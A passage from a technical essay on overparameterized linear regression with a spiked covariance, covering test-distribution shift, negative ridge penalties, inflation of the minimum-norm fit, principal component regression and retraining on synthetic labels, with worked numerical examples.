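Now keep the relation y = xᵀβ + ε and change only the distribution of the test inputs. The training data determine β̂, so the excess risk is (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ_T(β̂ − β), where Σ_T is the test covariance. Li and Sonthalia's general theorem allows the test data to have their own spike strength ℓ̃ and bulk variance ω. With L the learned fraction along the training spike, their terms add up to

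ω[(1 − 1/γ)(‖β‖² − a) + a(1 − L) + σ²/(γ − 1)] + ℓ̃a(1 − L)².

The training spike enters only through L and the test spike only through ℓ̃. This separates the two effects that compete when training and test share the same ℓ. The table shows the excess risk for γ = 10, β = u, σ² = 1 and ω = 1.

| Training spike ℓ | Test spike equal to ℓ | Test spike fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 7.49 |
| 8 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
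| 80 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

When the test distribution stays fixed, a stronger training spike always lowers the error. An experimenter who chooses the training inputs can therefore lower the error by spreading them along u, even in the range where Li and Sonthalia find that stronger spikes raise it. If the training spike stays fixed instead, the error grows with the test spike. A model trained with ℓ = 8 has an excess risk of 0.61 + 0.25ℓ̃ at test spike strength ℓ̃. This is about 20.6 at ℓ̃ = 80, compared with 1.01 for a model trained with ℓ = 80.

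A test spike in a direction v that belonged to the bulk in training adds ℓ̃ times the squared error along v to the test error. If β has a component along v, the estimator misses a fraction 1 − 1/γ of it, so the added error is large. If β has none, the added error comes only from the random fluctuation of β̂ along v and is of order 1/n. In the running example with 100 samples, it is about 0.0004 per unit of ℓ̃.

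Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, prove bounds of this kind for any test covariance. They split the training covariance into K major directions and a high-dimensional tail, as Tsigler and Bartlett do. Up to constants, and given enough samples, the bias is at most Tsigler and Bartlett's bound times

‖T‖ + (n/r_K)·(largest test variance in the tail)/(largest training variance in the tail).

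T compares the two covariances in the major directions, and r_K is the tail's effective rank. In the spiked model with K = 1, T is (ω + ℓ̃)/(1 + ℓ) and n/r_K is about 1/γ. For β = u and ℓ ≫ γ, the bound is close to ℓ̃γ²/ℓ² + ωγ/ℓ. The exact formula gives the same two terms, because 1 − L is close to γ/ℓ.

For benign overfitting, the training tail needs a high effective rank, but the test tail only has to be small overall, whatever its shape. Tang and colleagues say that when the tail is very high-dimensional, the span of the training inputs is nearly orthogonal to any test input. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Mallinar and co-authors, which covers independent features whose training and test covariances share their eigenvectors. They say its bias bound is looser than Tsigler and Bartlett's even when the distribution doesn't change.

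Tang and colleagues also construct a case where the shift greatly increases the excess risk. The training inputs have variance 1 in K directions, variance of order 1/√n in about √n more, and none elsewhere. The test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Without a penalty, the estimated coefficient in each weak direction has variance of order σ²/√n. With about √n such directions, the excess risk doesn't vanish as n grows. They prove that no positive ridge penalty brings it below order 1/√n. If the test inputs varied only in the K major directions and β lay within them, a suitable penalty would give order 1/n.

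### Neural networks and MNIST

Li and Sonthalia test whether the effect of alignment changes with α_Z in nonlinear models too. They train three-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000 on 500 points in 750 dimensions, with a spike of strength ℓ = d. Training uses full-batch gradient descent for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001. They vary the angle between β and u for three values of α_Z and average each result over 50 trials.

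According to the text, alignment hurts at α_Z = 0.1, helps at 1 and hurts again at 10. According to the figure's captions, alignment helps at 0.1, gives a mixed result at 1 and hurts at the largest value, which they list as 4 instead of 10. The linear theory is consistent with the text, since with γ = 1.5 and α_A = 1, alignment should help only for α_Z between 0.67 and 1.33.

The experiment is weaker evidence than Li and Sonthalia suggest in their conference slides, where they take it to show that the transitions are "not just an artifact of our linear model". With α_A = 1 and Gaussian inputs, an aligned target has an unpredictable part with variance close to (α_Z − 1)², which is about 0.81 at α_Z = 0.1 and 81 at α_Z = 10. A perpendicular target has no unpredictable part. This variance adds to every predictor's test error, so any well-trained model could show harm at both extremes, whether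 or not it overfits as minimum-norm regression does.

The experiment also can't test the paper's most surprising claim, that alignment can hurt when the target is linear in x, because at γ = 1.5 the linear theory predicts that alignment helps such a target however strong the spike is. A network test would need equal weights, more than two features per sample and a spike weaker than γ(γ − 2). The description of the experiment omits whether 100 gradient steps were enough for the networks to fit the training labels.

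The second experiment replaces the bulk with MNIST images of handwritten digits, each a vector of 784 raw pixel values between 0 and 1, and adds an artificial spike at a chosen angle to β. The labels are still synthetic. Each is a weighted sum of the spike and image parts plus noise, with each weight set to 1 or 4. Li and Sonthalia train the networks for 1,000 epochs and report a pattern similar to that in the first experiment.

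Two of the four combinations have equal weights, so they differ only in their signal-to-noise ratio. Pixel values aren't centred and vary far more in some directions than in others, so the images already have strong directions without the added spike. That spike has a variance of only τ² per image, where τ² is the paper's symbol for the bulk variance, so it corresponds to ℓ = 1 rather than ℓ = d. The theory for a single spike on a flat bulk makes no definite prediction for such data.

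## Whether exact fitting is the best choice: ridge, negative ridge and principal components

In the running example (γ = 10, ℓ = 8, β = u and σ² = 1), minimum-norm least squares has an excess risk of 2.61. Multiplying its coefficients by 1.72 lowers this to 1.24, and ridge regression with a penalty of −3.4 lowers it to 1.97. Both changes undo part of the shrinkage caused by the bulk and make the fit overshoot the training labels. A positive penalty increases the error here, though it helps when there is no spike or a very strong one.

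### How a ridge penalty changes the implicit ridge

Ridge regression with penalty λ replaces XXᵀ by XXᵀ + nλI. The argument that produced the learned fractions still works, with 1/κ now equal to the trace of (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹. A direction of variance v still has learned fraction v/(v + κ), but the fractions now add up to n(1 − λ/κ) instead of n. With one spike their sum is close to d/(1 + κ), so

λ = κ(1 − γ/(1 + κ)).

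*On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) uses the same relation for general covariances. At λ = 0 it gives κ = γ − 1. A positive λ raises κ and shrinks every coefficient more, while a negative λ lowers κ and shrinks them less. For γ = 10, κ is 9 at λ = 0, 10.1 at λ = 1 and 7.9 at λ = −1.

The penalty can't be arbitrarily negative. Ridge multiplies the component of the fit with sample eigenvalue x by x/(x + λ). As λ decreases below zero, this factor first diverges when −λ reaches the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. In the limit that eigenvalue is (√γ − 1)², so λ must stay above −(√γ − 1)², which is −4.68 for γ = 10. The relation between λ and κ gives the same bound, because λ reaches its minimum at κ = √γ − 1.

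### The sign of the best penalty

Without a spike, the best ridge penalty is λ = γσ²/‖β‖², which is positive when the labels have noise. For γ = 10 and ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, the best penalty is 10 and lowers the excess risk from 1.01 to 0.95.

With β = u, the general risk formula gives a total test error (the excess risk plus σ²) of

E(κ) = [(1 + ℓ)κ²/(1 + ℓ + κ)² + σ²] / [1 − γ/(1 + κ)²].

Lowering κ reduces the numerator, because the estimator misses less of the signal. It also reduces the denominator, because the coefficients fluctuate more between training sets. A small negative penalty helps if the numerator changes by the larger percentage. At κ = γ − 1 the derivative of the numerator is 2(1 + ℓ)²(γ − 1)/(γ + ℓ)³, and the relative change of the denominator is 2/[γ(γ − 1)]. Comparing the two and simplifying, a small negative λ lowers the error exactly when

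(γ − 1)³ℓ(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)³ > σ².

If only part of β lies along the spike, the left side is multiplied by a. The bulk part of β drops out because its effects on the numerator and denominator cancel at λ = 0. If β points in a random direction, a ≈ ‖β‖²/d, so the left side vanishes and the best penalty is positive.

For γ = 10 the left side is 9.0 at ℓ = 8 and 0.71 at ℓ = 1,000. With σ² = 1, the best penalty is therefore negative for the first spike and positive for the second, with numerical solutions λ ≈ −3.4 and λ ≈ 0.7. The negative penalty cuts the excess risk by a quarter, but the positive one lowers it only from 0.199 to 0.197. The best penalty is negative only for ℓ between about 0.93 and 700, where the spike is strong enough to make the signal worth recovering but the bulk still shrinks it too much.

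Wu and Xu prove a more general version. When features with larger variance have larger squared coefficients, raising the penalty λ from zero or any positive value increases the bias, so without label noise the best penalty is negative. When features with larger variance have smaller squared coefficients, a positive penalty helps even without noise. The variance part of the test error always falls as λ rises, so with enough label noise the best penalty is positive. They also show that the best penalty is never negative when γ < 1.

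They also give a noise threshold for a spectrum with two groups of features. Their assumptions exclude a single spike that carries a fixed share of the signal, but their threshold tends to the expression above if we shrink the stronger group towards one direction while holding its signal fixed.

Negative penalties can also help when the test distribution differs from the training one. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies this case and is one of several recent papers to find an optimal penalty at or below zero. Suppose the training features have no spike, the test features have one with ℓ̃ = 8 along β, and γ = 10 and σ² = 1. The best penalty is then about −3.8, and it lowers the excess risk from 7.49 to 6.84.

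### Rats, genes and a simulated spike

The first evidence from real data came from Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*. They predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the expression levels of 3,116 liver genes, choosing the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, each measurement had a clear best penalty above zero. With all the genes, five of the ten had their lowest error at the smallest penalty tried. Four others had their lowest error at a moderate penalty, but penalties near zero did almost as well. The experiment shows that increasing the penalty often doesn't help, but it included only positive penalties, so it doesn't show whether negative ones would.

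In a simulation with 64 samples and equicorrelated features, the best ridge penalty turned negative at around 600 features. At 1,000 features it was −150, on a scale that multiplies λ by n. The simulation used Σ = I + 0.1·11ᵀ and equal coefficients, so the spike strength is d/10 and β is parallel to u. The signal had ten times the variance of the noise.

The condition above gives a change of sign at 577 features, and minimising E(κ) at 1,000 features gives an optimal penalty of −147. The agreement is close for a limiting formula applied to 64 samples. However, the formula gives a total test error only about 1% lower than that of the minimum-norm fit.

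Kobak and colleagues conjectured that for any given spike there is a ratio of n to d at which the best penalty crosses zero. This holds only if the signal is strong enough for aℓ(1 + ℓ) to exceed σ², because the left side of the condition rises with γ towards aℓ(1 + ℓ).

A theorem shows that useless low-variance features act as a ridge penalty. If we add q columns of random noise, each with variance c/q, to any data matrix X, the product of the noise columns with their transpose tends to cI as q grows. The minimum-norm coefficients on the original features therefore tend to those of ridge regression with penalty c on XXᵀ. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) concludes that, in a model with d₀ useful features of equal variance, the best explicit penalty is the usual optimum, d₀σ²/‖β‖², minus the amount the noise features already supply, which can make it negative.

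In the spiked model, the bulk acts as a ridge penalty of 9, far more than the roughly 1/n that an analyst who knew the spike direction u would need. A negative λ can cancel only part of this penalty, because its magnitude must stay below the bulk's lowest eigenvalue.

With few samples, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ also varies from one training set to the next. Kobak and colleagues used 64 images of handwritten digits and 2,000 random nonlinear features to predict the digit. Averaged over 80 of their 100 training sets, the error was lowest at a penalty of about −80. In the other 20, the smallest eigenvalue was below 100, and the average error diverged at several points between −100 and 0.

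### Positive penalties and the growing absolute error

In simulations with ℓ = γ, Li and Sonthalia found that ridge regression did not stop the error from growing. They tried penalties of 0, 1, γ, γ² and dγ, but no negative ones.

The growing null risk explains why none of them helped. When β = u, the null risk is 1 + γ, and the minimum-norm fit leaves about a quarter of it, or γ/4, as error. This error comes from shrinkage, so any positive penalty makes it worse by increasing the unlearned fraction. On the scale used here, a penalty of γ doubles κ and raises the error to about 4γ/9, and a penalty of γ² leaves nearly the whole signal unlearned.

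A negative ridge penalty can reduce the test error. At γ = ℓ = 100 and σ² = 1, the excess risk is 25.0 for the minimum-norm fit and 3.4 for ridge with λ ≈ −78.5. As γ grows with ℓ = γ, the total error under the best penalty tends to 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.8, while the minimum-norm error diverges. If ℓ grows faster than γ, the formula for E(κ) gives an excess risk that tends to zero when κ grows faster than √γ but slower than √ℓ. The excess risk of the minimum-norm fit tends to zero only if ℓ grows faster than γ².

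If ℓ grows more slowly than γ, no allowed penalty keeps the error bounded. In this example, the best penalty is close to the limit of −81, so with few samples an unlucky training set could lead to a very large error.

### Inflating the minimum-norm solution

A simpler way to undo shrinkage is to multiply β̂ by a constant c > 1. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, calls this inflation and gives the best constant as the average of β̂ᵀΣβ divided by the average of β̂ᵀΣβ̂. For one spike with β = u, in the proportional limit, this is

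c = (1 + ℓ)L / [(1 + ℓ)L² + E/γ],

where L and E are the learned fraction and total test error of the minimum-norm fit. In the running example c is 4.5/2.61 = 1.72. The estimator then recovers 86% of the coefficient along u instead of 50%, but the errors in the bulk coefficients grow by the same factor of 1.72.

Inflation helps when c exceeds 1, which happens exactly when

a(γ − 1)²ℓ(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)² > σ².

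This condition is easier to satisfy than the one for a negative penalty, by a factor of (γ + ℓ)/(γ − 1). At γ = 10 and ℓ = 1,000, inflation helps when σ² is below about 79, whereas a negative penalty helps only below 0.71. Bhandarkar and Hanin found that one gradient step on a linear network beats every ridge fit when a/σ² is between the point where inflation begins to help and the point where the best ridge penalty reaches zero.

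Inflation beats negative ridge in the running example because negative ridge boosts the most useful component least. The top sample eigenvector accounts for three quarters of what the fit learns about u, but ridge with λ = −3.4 multiplies the component along it by only 1.2, compared with 3.8 for the component at the lower edge of the bulk.

Freeman proves that, for Gaussian inputs, inflation lowers the error when d/n goes to infinity, the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most a small fraction of tr(Σ)/n, and β aligns with the strong directions more than a random vector would. For one spike of fixed strength, the alignment requirement becomes aℓ(1 + ℓ) > σ², which is the limit of the condition above as γ grows. In simulations with equicorrelated features drawn from four different distributions, inflation did better than negative ridge every time.

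The best constant also gave a slightly lower error than the best negative penalty on the handwritten digits used by Kobak and colleagues, with centred and rescaled features (p ≈ 0.03). It did not help on the liver data.

The constant c has to be estimated from data. Freeman does this by setting aside a small part of the sample and regressing its labels on the fit's predictions, which requires no knowledge of Σ or β. The theory for this step requires splitting the remaining data into many parts, fitting each separately and adding up the fits. Adding works better than averaging because each small part recovers only a tiny share of the signal.

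### Regression on the top sample components

If the signal lies along a strong spike, we could try to drop the bulk altogether. Principal component regression projects the inputs onto the m sample eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and runs ordinary regression on the projections. Keeping all n of them gives back the minimum-norm fit. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, derive its exact limiting risk. For β = u the bias is

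(1 − L_m) + ℓ(1 − L_m)²,

where L_m is the sum of the squared cosines between u and the m kept eigenvectors. This is the earlier bias formula with L_m in place of L. With m = 1 the variance is only of order 1/n.

The table compares the excess risks for γ = 10, β = u and σ² = 1. The constants and penalties are the best for each spike, computed from the limiting formulas.

| Estimator | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 8 | ℓ = 1,000 |
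|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 3 | 9 | 1,001 |
| Minimum-norm fit | 1.99 | 2.61 | 0.199 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.197 |
| Minimum-norm fit, inflated | 1.84 | 1.24 | 0.122 |
| Top sample component only | 3.00 | 3.75 | 0.108 |
| Top sample component only, inflated | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.010 |

At ℓ = 2, no eigenvalue separates from the bulk, so regression on the top component alone does no better than predicting zero. At ℓ = 8, dropping the other components lowers the learned fraction from 0.5 to 0.375. At ℓ = 1,000, the top eigenvector is almost parallel to u, so the other components contribute mostly error.

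Inflating the fitted slope also helps regression on the top component. At ℓ = 8 the training inputs have variance 20.25 along the top sample eigenvector, but new inputs have variance 4 in that direction. The eigenvector partly reflects random variation in the training sample, so the fitted slope is too small for new data by a factor of 9/4.

Green and Romanov find that the best number of components to keep can be a few, all or a fraction in between, even when the signal lies entirely along the spikes. They therefore warn against the common habit of plotting the eigenvalues and discarding everything that looks like bulk. In the example, it is best to keep all the components at ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 8, those with sample eigenvalues above about 5 at ℓ = 80, and only the top one at ℓ = 1,000.

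Their closed-form rule for the error in the coefficients needs a correction. It keeps a bulk component if the component's eigenvalue exceeds a threshold that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as ‖β‖²/σ². With that definition, the rule keeps only the top component in the running example, which gives a coefficient error of 0.625, but keeping all components gives 0.611. The rule is correct if the ratio is instead defined as (1 + ℓ)‖β‖²/σ², the signal variance divided by the noise variance.

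They also study a latent-factor model with 400 samples and 20 hidden variables. With enough features, the best number of principal components equals the number of hidden variables. The best ridge penalty in this model tends to zero, as Hastie and colleagues had found. But regression on the 20 components has a lower error than tuned ridge at large finite d, because dropping the bulk components removes their implicit penalty, while a positive ridge penalty can only add to it.

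### Mixing real and synthetic labels

A fitted model can also supply labels for its own retraining. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* keeps the inputs X fixed and repeats the regression many times. Each round draws new real labels, makes synthetic ones by adding noise to the previous fit's predictions, and fits a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the real labels.

For the minimum-norm fit, the spike has no effect on the best weight. Every round projects onto the same row space, so the bias stays the same. The noise in one round is a mixture of new noise and a share 1 − w of the previous round's noise, and in the long run the variance settles at

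[w² + (1 − w)²]/[w(2 − w)]

times its usual value. This factor is lowest at w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it also equals 0.618. In the running example the excess risk falls from 2.61 to 2.57, because nearly all of it is bias. Averaging all the real labels would remove more noise, but the procedure is meant for cases where old labels can't be kept, for legal reasons or because they have become unreliable.

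With a positive ridge penalty, mixing affects the signal too. The synthetic labels come from a fit that has already shrunk the signal, and the next fit shrinks it again. Over repeated rounds, the average of each component settles at the value given by ridge regression on real labels alone with penalty λ/w, where w is the weight on real labels. Putting half the weight on synthetic labels therefore doubles the effective penalty, which is harmful when the signal lies along a spike that the fit already shrinks too much. For the spiked covariance, the paper proves that there is a single best weight, which puts at least half on the real labels.
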